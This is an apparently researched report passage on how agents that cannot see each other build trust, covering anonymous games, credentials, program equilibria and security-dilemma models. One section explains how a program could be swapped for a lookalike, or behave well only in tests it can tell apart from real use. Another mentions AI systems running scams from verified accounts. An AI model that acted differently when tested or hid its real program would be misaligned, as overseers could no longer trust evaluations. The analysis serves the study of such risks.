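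In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) extended the result far beyond contagion. They proved that sufficiently patient players can achieve essentially any outcome that would be possible if everyone could see everyone else's identity and actions, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could hold him to. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

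The players in their proof are not allowed to talk, so they send messages through their moves. To send a 1, the player whose turn it is repeats one move for many rounds, then another for the same number of rounds. To send a 0, he reverses the order. The players use this code to report what happened in a randomly chosen round, and together the reports reveal what any one player did. Suppose four people play in two pairs, and three of them each report having cooperated with a partner who cooperated. The number of people in pairs where both cooperated must be even, so the fourth must have cooperated too.

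The theorem assumes a fixed group whose members all know the plan, count rounds on the same calendar and are rational and very patient. Larger groups require more patience. Deb and colleagues call their result a benchmark and consider the construction much too complicated to describe how people behave. An agent that can vanish violates the assumption of a fixed group, and it may not know or follow the plan.

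Ellison noted that even one habitual defector is enough to ruin contagion. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, proved that if each player has the same small chance of being someone who always defects, cooperation disappears as an anonymous group grows, whatever strategies the others use and however patient they are. A rational player bears the whole sacrifice of cooperating, while the benefit spreads over everyone he might meet, so he cooperates only if one more defector would noticeably reduce cooperation in the group. But one more defector makes almost no difference when nobody can predict the number of defectors to within a few dozen.

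Their formula gives an upper limit on what rational players can earn. The limits below are for the payoffs in Friedman and Resnick's game and a 20% chance that any player is a habitual defector.

| Size of the anonymous group | Most that rational players can average, compared with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 2% |

People can respond by keeping to small groups. In a simple version of the model, the best group size is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the chance that a given player is a habitual defector. The best size is therefore far smaller when one person in five is a habitual defector than when one in a hundred is. But members give up whatever they could have gained by dealing with outsiders.

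Large groups can cooperate if players recognise one another and can talk before each meeting. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, players exchange blacklists of people who have cheated and defect only against the people listed. A pseudonym is enough to recognise someone by, but only if its owner can't easily replace it.

A listener without a blacklist can still stay with partners who have treated her well. Rob and Yang (2005), in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, studied a community of habitual defectors, habitual cooperators and players who do whatever benefits them most. They found that the freedom to keep or leave a partner makes cooperation easier, even when no information passes between pairs. A calculating agent that betrays the listener loses her trust and has to start again with a new partner.

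## Can an agent prove its intentions without revealing its identity?

Testing an agent over a series of deals takes time, and a listener may have only one deal to offer. The agent could instead try to prove to her, before she joins, who it is, some fact about itself, or how it will decide once she has joined. Her gain or loss depends on that decision, and proof of the agent's identity or of a fact about it doesn't establish what the decision will be.

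If the agent proves it is a particular company, she knows whom to sue and where to look up its record, but the company may still intend to exploit her. A proven fact is evidence of cooperative intent only if cooperative agents can prove it more often than exploiters can. Suppose the odds that a concealed agent is cooperative are again 4 to 3, and that 90% of cooperative agents and 75% of exploiters can prove they have 1,000 in the bank. Even a flawless proof then raises the odds only to 1.6 to 1, which is less than the 3 to 1 she needs.

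### Proving a fact without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind listener has two balls that look identical to her, and the agent claims that they differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The agent then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, it could only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers she can be almost certain that the colours differ, though she still doesn't know which ball is which colour. A film of the session wouldn't convince anyone else, because the two of them could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

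Digital versions replace the balls with mathematical challenges that only someone who holds certain secret data can answer every time. An agent can use one to prove that it holds a certificate digitally signed by a bank, without showing the certificate or the name on it. But zero-knowledge proofs work on statements about data and calculations, so they can't prove that a person plans to behave well next week unless the person leaves the decision to a program.

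Most facts worth proving also need somebody to vouch for them. In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) proposed that people use a different pseudonym with every organisation and carry credentials from one pseudonym to another. He illustrated the idea with paper and envelopes. The holder writes all her pseudonyms on a slip and seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper, with a window showing only the pseudonym the issuer knows. The issuer stamps a repeating pattern across the outside, and the carbon copies it onto the whole slip. She then moves the slip to a new envelope, whose window shows a different pseudonym and the part of the pattern next to it. Anyone looking through this window can see that the issuer vouched for the person behind the pseudonym, but can't discover the pseudonym the issuer knew, even by asking the issuer.

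In the computerised version, the holder can reveal less than the whole credential, for example only that her income falls within a certain range. But a concealed agent can be surer of its privacy than the listener can be of the credential. Chaum proved mathematically that organisations can't link the pseudonyms, however much computing power they use. The protection against forged credentials rested on codes that nobody knew how to break but nobody had proved secure.

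The listener also has to trust that the issuer checked the fact properly and that the agent didn't borrow the credential. Suppose an issuer vouches for agents that have completed fifty honest deals, and that 60% of cooperative agents and 5% of exploiters have earned the credential. Seeing it would raise her odds that the agent is cooperative from 4:3 to 16:1. If another 25% of exploiters can rent one, the odds rise only to 2.7:1, and she should decline.

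Anonymous credentials can also give an agent something to lose. In one of Chaum's examples, a credit clearinghouse gives a holder a credential allowing him to borrow $100. When he repays the shop, it gives him a second credential to return to the clearinghouse. If the clearinghouse receives nothing within a year, it assumes he has defaulted. It never learns which shop he used. Chaum also suggested that organisations could periodically certify that a holder had committed no serious abuse, and that others could refuse to deal with anyone who lacked this certificate. The threat of losing the certificate works like a bond and, like a bond, requires someone to judge complaints.

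### Proving that there is a person behind an account

Chaum's system included an "is-a-person" organisation, which would take a thumbprint from each applicant and give each person only one signature. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) revived the idea in *Personhood credentials* because AI systems were becoming hard to tell from people online. A personhood credential shows a website only that its holder is a real person who has not already used the credential there. The issuer gives each person at most one. The holder proves possession with a zero-knowledge proof, so neither the issuer nor the websites can trace the holder's activity across sites. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

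Some of the parts already existed in 2024. Adler and colleagues point to the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for digital credentials, the European Union's work on privacy-preserving digital wallets, and British Columbia's Person Credential, which they consider especially relevant. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, describes Idena, a blockchain that tests whether its participants are human and unique, and a scheme that recognises people by their irises and uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep them anonymous. A test taken at a keyboard is probably the least reliable way to establish personhood, since AI systems keep getting better at passing them. That is why Adler and colleagues want enrolment to require an offline step at some point, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document.

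A personhood credential doesn't show what its holder intends, but it can change the odds that an account holder is cooperative by limiting how many accounts each person runs. Suppose 400 cooperative people each run one account on a marketplace, and 30 exploiters each run ten. The odds that an account belongs to a cooperative person are 4 to 3. If the marketplace allows only one account per person, the odds rise to about 13 to 1, even though nobody's intentions have changed. As with once-only pseudonyms, the marketplace can also ban a person permanently without knowing who they are.

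These gains shrink if people can get more than one credential. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single body decides who may take part online. If there were five issuers and each exploiter got a credential from every one, while honest people used only one, the odds would be 2.7 to 1 and the listener should decline. People may also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service sets no limit, with people verifying accounts and then handing them over to AI systems. They would counter this with expiry dates and repeated checks. Someone could still let an AI system run a dating scam from his one verified account, and Adler and colleagues claim only that he will deceive fewer people with one account than with many.

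Even when an agent discloses that it is software, a listener may want to know which program it is, who operates it and for whom it acts. An identifier for an AI agent could carry any of these facts. Adler and colleagues suggest giving the agent a personhood credential to show that a real person stands behind it, without naming that person. If the agent did harm and the person did nothing about it, a service could stop that person from verifying any more agents.

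They found few agreed rules on such disclosure in 2024. US federal legislation introduced in 2023 would have required people to disclose that they were using a bot, but not whose bot it was, and it had not become law. They expected a fuller framework for identifying agents and the people behind them to be necessary, and they recommended exploring an equivalent of HTTPS, which lets a browser check that it has reached the right website. But identifying an agent would not prove that its intentions are good, just as a valid HTTPS certificate does not prove that a shop is honest. Adler and colleagues add that, by the unravelling argument, agents without a credential may come to look suspicious, though only once most honest agents have one.

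### Programs that read each other

If a program will make the agent's decision, the listener can try to examine the decision itself. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzed games in which two players submit programs that can read each other before choosing. Suppose they play a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Friedman and Resnick's game. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

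If both submit it, each program compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so both players earn 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program detects the difference and defects, and the player who changed earns at most 0. Neither gains by changing, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold him to. Cooperation among anonymous people who meet at random required a fixed group and great patience, but here a single meeting is enough. Neither program needs information about who wrote the other.

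The rule is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two programs that implement the same idea in different programming languages would also defect against each other. A player could add a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs to include.

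In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced comparing texts with searching for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as FairBot can prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Their code implies that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. This seems circular, because it doesn't show that such a proof exists. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. The statement that both FairBots cooperate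 meets that condition, so it has a proof, and both programs cooperate. This works even if they are written in different languages, and also if each program searches only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

The result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, matched a FairBot with a limited search against its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They proved that the FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates, whatever limit the two share. With the payoffs above, the more trusting program loses 1 and the FairBot gains 2. Unlike a listener, neither program considers how common honest partners are, but the result still illustrates the risk of trusting an agent merely for lack of proof that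 it is dangerous.

A program can also be safe for one listener and dangerous for another. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider wasteful because FairBot could earn more by defecting. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. If an agent shows that its program cooperated with a hundred careful partners, the listener should still ask how it treats partners that cooperate unconditionally.

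Proofs about complicated programs are hard to find. A simpler method is to run the other program and observe what it does, but two programs that run each other would never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the other program and cooperating if that program does. If ε is 5%, two such programs go through about 20 nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright, and every simulation above it then cooperates too. However, the program also cooperates with a defector 5% of the time. It can be used against programs whose code is hard to interpret, because it only has to run them.

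The joint project is simpler than a prisoner's dilemma because only the agent can betray anyone. The listener needs to know only what the agent's program does after she joins. If the program cooperates, she gets 10 no matter who submitted it. Like a bond, the program doesn't reveal the agent's character, but she doesn't need to know that for this deal.

### Disclosing a secret only to a program that won't misuse it

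An agent may be able to prove that it deserves trust but fear what the listener will do with the proof. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses the example of two countries close to war over a territory to study this problem. Country 1 proposes a split, and Country 2 accepts it or fights. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong.

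A strong Country 2 expects 0.7 from fighting and rejects any smaller share, while a weak one accepts 0.1. If Country 1 offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.1, it has an 80% chance of keeping 0.9 and a 20% chance of a war worth 0.1 to it, for an average of 0.74. Country 1 therefore offers 0.1, and Country 2 fights if it is strong.

Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose that if Country 1 launches a surprise attack on the weak point, it gains 0.2 and Country 2 loses 0.3, but if it attacks the other place, it loses 0.4. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, but it will once it knows the weak point. A strong Country 2 that admitted inspectors would receive its 0.7 and then lose 0.3 in the attack, so it keeps them out and fights. Unravelling fails here, even though the evidence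 is genuine and free to show, because showing it also exposes Country 2 to attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a device, such as a program, that reads the other side's device before disclosing anything or acting. Country 2's device admits inspectors only if Country 1's device commits to leaving the weak point alone and offering a strong army a fair share, say 0.8. If Country 1 uses any other device, Country 2 discloses nothing and punishes Country 1.

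| | Country 1's average | Strong Country 2 | Weak Country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discloses | 0.74 | 0.7, after a war | 0.1 |
| A strong Country 2 discloses without conditions | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| It discloses only to a device that commits | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The device prevents the war and leaves nobody worse off than without disclosure. Country 1 would prefer unconditional disclosure, but a strong Country 2 would never agree to it.

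They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome in which each type of player gets at least what it could secure against opponents who punish it while keeping their own secrets. The theorem assumes that players can't disclose false facts, that each device can read the others and binds its owner, and that all the players share a source of random numbers. The players must also agree on an outcome beforehand, which may be hard if several look fair.

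The devices in the theorem recognise one another by exact match, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a version that simulates the other programs and checks whether they disclose and cooperate. This version sometimes cooperates without checking, so a cheat can gain a little. If it does so with a probability of 1%, the cheat gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

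A concealed agent could protect its own name in this way. Suppose it has a good record under a name and would lose 50 if that name were exposed. It could disclose the name only to a program that looks up the record, reports whether the record is good and then erases the name. The listener would learn whether the agent has a good record without being able to expose its name. However, a good record doesn't prove what the agent will do this time.

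### Is the program shown the program that runs?

Tennenholtz assumed that both players give their programs to a shared computer, which runs exactly what it receives. A listener who receives a file from a concealed agent has no such computer, so the agent may be running a different program. Even in Tennenholtz's setting, the computer only works out which action each program selects and may not carry out that action itself. An agent could run the program it showed the listener, get the answer "behave" and ignore it.

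Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program he submits, he could replace it with one that looks the same to the other player but acts as he likes. They proved that if both players can do this, pairs of programs can support only the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. In the joint project, an exploiter would show the listener a program that cooperates, run one that looks the same and take 20 instead of 8, so reading the program would leave the listener with the same odds as before.

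Testing a program without reading it leaves a similar gap. If the program exploited people at random in 1% of deals, 100 trial deals would catch it about 63% of the time. If it exploited people only when real money arrived, trials without real money would never catch it. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from real use. For the same reason, DiGiovanni and Clifton's design hides from each program how deep it is in the chain of simulations, so that it can't cooperate in simulations and defect in the real interaction.

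Reading the code may not be enough either. In an AI system built on a neural network, any commitment is spread over a huge number of learned parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. The listener may then have only a rough idea of which program she faces. Duclaux and colleagues model this case with a program that receives a probability for each program the other side might be running. It cooperates if the programs that would cooperate with it have a combined probability of at least a set minimum. For the listener, that minimum would be 0.75, her trust threshold. A program like this can be exploited, unlike one that can read the exact code. In Duclaux and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation increased as programs could see more of each other.

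Attested hardware is one answer to the problem of substitution. Some chips can calculate a digital fingerprint of the program they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If this fingerprint matches that of the program the listener examined, the chip is running that program, and she need not know who owns the chip. But she has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key, as researchers have done with some commercial chips. The signature also covers only what the chip loaded. If the program takes instructions from its owner or downloads new code while it runs, its behaviour can change greatly while its fingerprint stays the same.

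She could also ask an inspector she trusts to read the program in private and tell her only whether it behaves. This suits a concealed agent because showing her the code could reveal who wrote it. Suppose the inspector approves 98% of programs that behave and 10% of those that exploit. If agents must run what they submitted, approval raises her odds of good behaviour from 4 to 3 to about 13 to 1. If they can change the program the next day, every exploiter will submit one that behaves, and approval will barely change her odds. Inspection therefore needs something like attested hardware to show that the approved program is still running. Hardware alone would not be enough unless she could judge the program herself.

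DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a way to do without an inspector. Each AI agent would place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's full code but could not act on the outside world. The copies would report only what their devices had decided to do and disclose. If one of them tried to send out a fact that another agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. Both sides would have to trust the box and be sure that each copy matched the original agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal, and wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

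Later changes remain a problem when the harm can come after the program has finished. Suppose the listener gives the agent her customer list, and an attested program is designed to delete it after use. The attestation protects her well if the list never leaves the chip in readable form. But if the agent's owner can read it even once, he can keep a copy after the program deletes its own.

A person has no source code to show, but he can hand over a decision to a program, as eBay bidders do when they let software bid for them. The listener can rely on this when the program controls everything that could hurt her. If they are exchanging a payment for a file, a program that holds both and releases them together prevents the agent from cheating on delivery, although the file may still be worthless. If the agent has to repair her roof, the program can hold the money, but it can't make the agent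 do the work well.

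## What changes when each side fears the other and cannot tell what it is?

So far in this report, the agent could exploit the listener, but she could only join or decline. If each can attack the other, a cooperative agent also has something to fear, and it may strike first or hide for that reason alone.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether mutual fear could lead two people to fight when neither wants to. In the book version, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

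### When striking first is safer

Suppose two agents discover each other, and each must choose whether to strike or hold back before seeing what the other does. Neither can avoid the encounter, because the other knows where it is. The table shows the payoffs for a cooperative agent, which prefers peace to winning a fight.

| | The other holds back | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | −30 |
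| It strikes | 8 | −10 |

An exploiter gets 8 from peace and 20 from striking an agent that holds back, so it always strikes. If 5% of agents are exploiters and the other cooperative agents hold back, a cooperative agent averages 8 by holding back and 7.1 by striking, so it holds back. If 20% are exploiters, it averages 2 by holding back and 4.4 by striking, so it strikes. Two cooperative agents that meet will then strike each other and lose 10 each, when they could have gained 10 each by holding back. Striking becomes the better choice once more than one agent in eleven, or about 9%, is an exploiter. The trust threshold is therefore about 0.91, compared with 0.75 when the listener could decline and get 0.

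Schelling used a similar table, in which each side gets 1 from peace, h from a successful surprise attack, −h from suffering one, and 0 if both attack. Each side should hold back if the chance that the other will attack regardless is below 1 − h. That threshold is 50% when h is 0.5, but only 5% when h is 0.95.

Schelling found that each side's fear of the other's fear doesn't add to the danger, as long as both sides know the chance that the other is an exploiter and calculate correctly. If 5% of agents are exploiters, each cooperative agent can see that 5% is too few to make another cooperative agent strike, so it only has to worry about the exploiters themselves.

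Mutual fear escalates if people become more likely to shoot as they become more frightened. Armed forces can behave the same way without panicking, because their warning systems can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. Suppose 4% of agents are exploiters, and each side accepts another 0.6 percentage points of false alarms for every percentage point of danger it sees. Each side's false alarms add to the danger the other sees, so the danger each sees rises from 4% to 10%, which is enough to make both strike deliberately.

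Schelling concluded that a side can gain by making its own surprise attacks harder. He compared this to two distrustful partners who put separate padlocks on their vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

### How a few exploiters can infect everyone

In Schelling's basic model, a small risk does no further harm while it stays below the threshold. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that a small risk can be disastrous when agents differ in how ready they are to fight. In their model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Suppose both get 0 if neither builds, and a government that doesn't build loses 10 if the other does. Building brings a gain of 0.08 if the other side is unarmed, and its cost, which only the builder knows, is equally likely to be anything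 from 0 to 8. Only the 1% of governments with costs below 0.08 would build if they were sure the other side would stay unarmed.

A government with a cost of 0.15 would prefer that neither side build. But it faces a 1% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.1, and this together with the small gain outweighs its cost. The same is true of every government with a cost below about 0.18, so 2.2% of governments build. That gives governments with costs below 0.30 reason to build too, which raises the share to 3.8%. By the fifteenth step every government builds, at an average cost of 4, although 99% of them would have stayed unarmed if they could have been sure of the other side.

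The chain continues only if, at every step, enough governments are just slightly more peaceful than the last group to arm. Baliga and Sjöström add that the contagion can't occur if one side's preferences are common knowledge. If one government can prove that it is peaceful, its opponent has less to fear. The peaceful government knows this, so both can relax.

Fear may also lead a weak government to hide how strong it is. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction can refuse inspections. The resulting doubt can deter an attack, though not always, so the country has less reason to build the weapons. An agent that refuses to show its strength may therefore be hiding weakness.

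### Why talk can calm both sides

Every government in the arms race model wants its opponent unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so a promise not to arm isn't self-signalling. The same problem made the agent's promise worthless in the joint project. Talk can still help in the arms race because both governments speak before either acts, and most governments want to match what the other does.

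In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government announces that it is a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. The very tough governments, which are the most ready to arm, and the normal ones, which are the least ready, both say "dove". The fairly tough ones in between say "hawk".

| Announcements | What the governments then do |
|---|---|
| Both say "dove" | Normal governments stay unarmed and very tough ones arm |
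| Both say "hawk" | Neither arms |
| One says "dove" and the other "hawk" | Both arm |

A very tough government says "dove" because most others that say it will stay unarmed, which lets it arm alone. A normal one says "dove" because saying "hawk" would usually start an arms race. A fairly tough one says "hawk" so that it can be sure what the other side will do. It finds it too risky to stay unarmed among governments that say "dove", because some of them are lying, and too expensive to arm against everybody.

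These announcements remove the fairly tough governments from the group that says "dove". Fear can then no longer spread through them from the very tough governments to the normal ones. The table applies the model to the costs used above, with a larger or smaller gain from arming when the other side does not. Without talk, everyone arms in all three cases.

| Governments that would always arm | Neither arms | Only one arms | Both arm |
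|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Even so, saying "dove" is weak evidence that a government is normal. In the middle row, about 80% of governments are normal and all of them say "dove", as do about 71% of the others. Hearing it raises the odds that a government is normal from about 4:1 to 5.8:1. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the most aggressive governments will never identify themselves, because doing so would make their opponents arm. Their example is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one but didn't intend to keep to it.

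Talk also stops working when the advantage of striking first is large. Most governments would then want to attack whether or not their opponent did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A concession of the right size

If talk can't expose the worst types, a cooperative state may need to make a concession that an exploiter wouldn't copy. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a 2005 book, the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how large that concession should be. Yoder and Haynes present his model with small numbers in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). Two states meet twice, with lower stakes the first time. At full stakes, a cooperative state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a partner that cooperates. For an exploiter, these payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if neither side cooperates, and loses 1 if it cooperates but the other doesn't.

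Suppose each state thinks the other has only a 20% chance of being cooperative. In a single meeting, it would need that chance to be 50% before it cooperated, so neither state would cooperate. Suppose instead that they meet twice, and the first meeting is half size. A cooperative state averages 0.2 over both meetings if it cooperates in the first, and 0.1 if it refuses. An exploiter averages 0.2 if it exploits the other side at once, and 0.1 if it cooperates first and betrays it later. Only cooperative states therefore cooperate in the first meeting, and two that do can trust each other in the second.

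If the first meeting were only 30% of full size, an exploiter would do better to cooperate and wait. At 80%, a cooperative state would find it too dangerous to cooperate. To avoid both problems with these payoffs, the first meeting has to be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) of full size, where t is the chance that the other side is cooperative.

| Chance that the other state is cooperative | Smallest first meeting that exposes an exploiter | Largest that a cooperative state will risk |
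|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% of full size | Full size |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% |

The range exists because both kinds of state lose equally when their trust is misplaced, but only an exploiter gives up a gain by behaving well. Kydd's general condition is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He concluded that cooperative states can find a suitable concession however little they trust each other at the start. The table suggests this may be hard in practice. When the chance is 5%, a concession of 9% is too small to prove anything and one of 12% is too dangerous. Two agents that can't tell what the other is are unlikely to estimate the chance so precisely.

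Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Under the INF Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846, more than twice as many as the United States. A year later Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those missiles and troops. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so it could accept the risk that the West would take advantage.

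Greiner's *The INF Treaty in Perspective* also attributes the treaty to the trust that Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan developed after a rough start. The case fits Kydd's model but can't confirm it alone, because the Soviet economy was in trouble and a hostile leader might have made some of the same cuts to save money.

### Can states know each other's intentions?

*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions, so great powers will go on competing. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, warns that this uncertainty drives great powers to strengthen their forces and alliances, which can lead to arms races and even wars. In a later book, Rosato argues that the United States and the Soviet Union still mistrusted each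 other at the end of the Cold War, the period Kydd uses as his example.

Rosato and other scholars known as offensive realists think that a concession can never show whether a state is frightened or hostile. They argue that a hostile state can also make any concession that is safe enough for a frightened one, and that a frightened state won't dare to make a concession large enough to put off a hostile one.

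Glaser, Kydd and colleagues debated Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Kydd's model counters the realist argument because it always contains some concession large enough that a hostile state wouldn't make it, but small enough that a cooperative state would. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state can't ignore such a concession and keep assuming the worst. They also discuss a model by Acharya and Ramsay that seems to support the realists, but states in that model can only use cheap talk, so it doesn't address concessions.

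A state can cooperate without being certain of the other side's intentions, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify competition. In the first table, a cooperative agent holds back once the odds that the other side is cooperative exceed 10 to 1. If the odds start at 4 to 1, a concession from the other side raises them enough when all cooperative agents would make it and fewer than 40% of exploiters would. The realists' case is stronger when a mistake would be catastrophic. If the victim of a surprise attack lost 300 instead of 30, the odds would have to exceed 145 to 1, and a concession would be enough only if fewer than 3% of exploiters would make it.

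Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found partial support for it. As the model predicts, cooperative players recognised each other best when the first stakes were intermediate. But players cooperated much less often than it predicts, and even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, contrary to Kydd's claim that states can overcome it. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that policy-makers who already distrust the other side may dismiss its cooperative signals, which could explain this result. Concessions that require sacrifice do inform people, but a state that makes one shouldn't expect a frightened opponent to give it full credit.

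### Two civilisations with nothing in common

Unlike rival states, humanity and a civilisation from another star would share no planet, biology or history of wars and treaties. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, question whether the two could communicate. Supporters of Active SETI, the practice of deliberately contacting possible civilisations, assume that a message from one would arrive by radio in a code people could translate.

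The paper's subtitle mentions radical translation, the philosopher W. V. Quine's term for working out a completely unknown language. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, but still can't be sure whether the word means a rabbit or some part of one. The receiver of a radio message has less to go on, because they can't see what the sender is referring to. Two civilisations might recognise each other's prime numbers, but they couldn't learn each other's words for peace from that.

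The subtitle also mentions the Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears that the other will. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) made a similar idea famous by comparing civilisations to armed hunters who hide in the dark and shoot anyone they find. The argument depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

The first claim is that other civilisations care about survival. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* argues that any advanced civilisation would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goals. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply aggression. A civilisation that wants to survive has a reason to remove threats, but an equally good reason not to start a war it might lose.

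A second premise is that the chance of hostility is high enough to justify a strike. On Planetary Radio's *The policy implications of active SETI* (2023), the astronomer Jacob Haqq-Misra argued that nobody can know in advance whether contact would be good or bad for humanity. There is no reference class from which to estimate a figure like the listener's 80%. If the victim of a surprise attack would lose 300, a 0.7% chance of hostility is enough to make striking the better choice in the first table. Nobody could show whether the true chance is above or below that.

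The argument also assumes that the two sides can't reassure each other, which is more plausible. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments know what "dove" means and hear each other before they act, but civilisations 100 light years apart would need 200 years for one question and its answer. In Kydd's model, states know how much the other side gives up by making a concession, but a civilisation that watched another dismantle a machine might not know whether it had been a weapon.

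Distance weakens the case for attack at least as much as the case for talk. A weapon travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 1,000 years to cover those 100 light years, and it couldn't stop anything the other side launched in the meantime. In the first table, a cooperative agent has reason to strike only because striking cuts the damage from 30 to 10 when the other side strikes too. If striking didn't reduce the damage, a cooperative agent would do better to hold back, however likely the other side was to strike. An attacker could still hope to destroy a young civilisation long before it became dangerous, but it would have to predict the target's development over many centuries, and any survivors might retaliate.

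The energy needed for an attack might not deter an advanced civilisation. A 1,000-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries roughly three-quarters of the energy that humanity uses in a year. A society with far more energy than ours might consider this a small amount, even after adding the energy lost in launching the object.

Other civilisations could be a stronger deterrent. Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unobserved, and that their presence could prevent the trap. One possible reason is that an attack would reveal the attacker to witnesses, who would then have reason to fear it. Suppose that a surprise attack inflicts a loss of 300 on its victim, and that a witness has a one-in-five chance of later inflicting the same loss on the attacker. A cooperative civilisation would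 then hold back as long as the hostile share was below 21%, instead of 0.7%. The witnesses would have to notice the attack and trace it, which is far from certain.

Silence can be justified on much weaker premises than attack. A civilisation that expects little from contact loses almost nothing by staying quiet, even if it thinks hostility unlikely. Silence is therefore poor evidence about other civilisations, because we would observe it whether they were peaceful, hostile or non-existent. Staying silent also does not guarantee concealment. Earth's atmosphere has contained plenty of oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, and a distant astronomer might take that as a sign of life. Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020) reports, however, that stray radio transmissions are harder to detect than researchers once thought, and that even if the galaxy held 10,000 technological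 species, a search would have to cover 10 to 20 million stars on average to find one.

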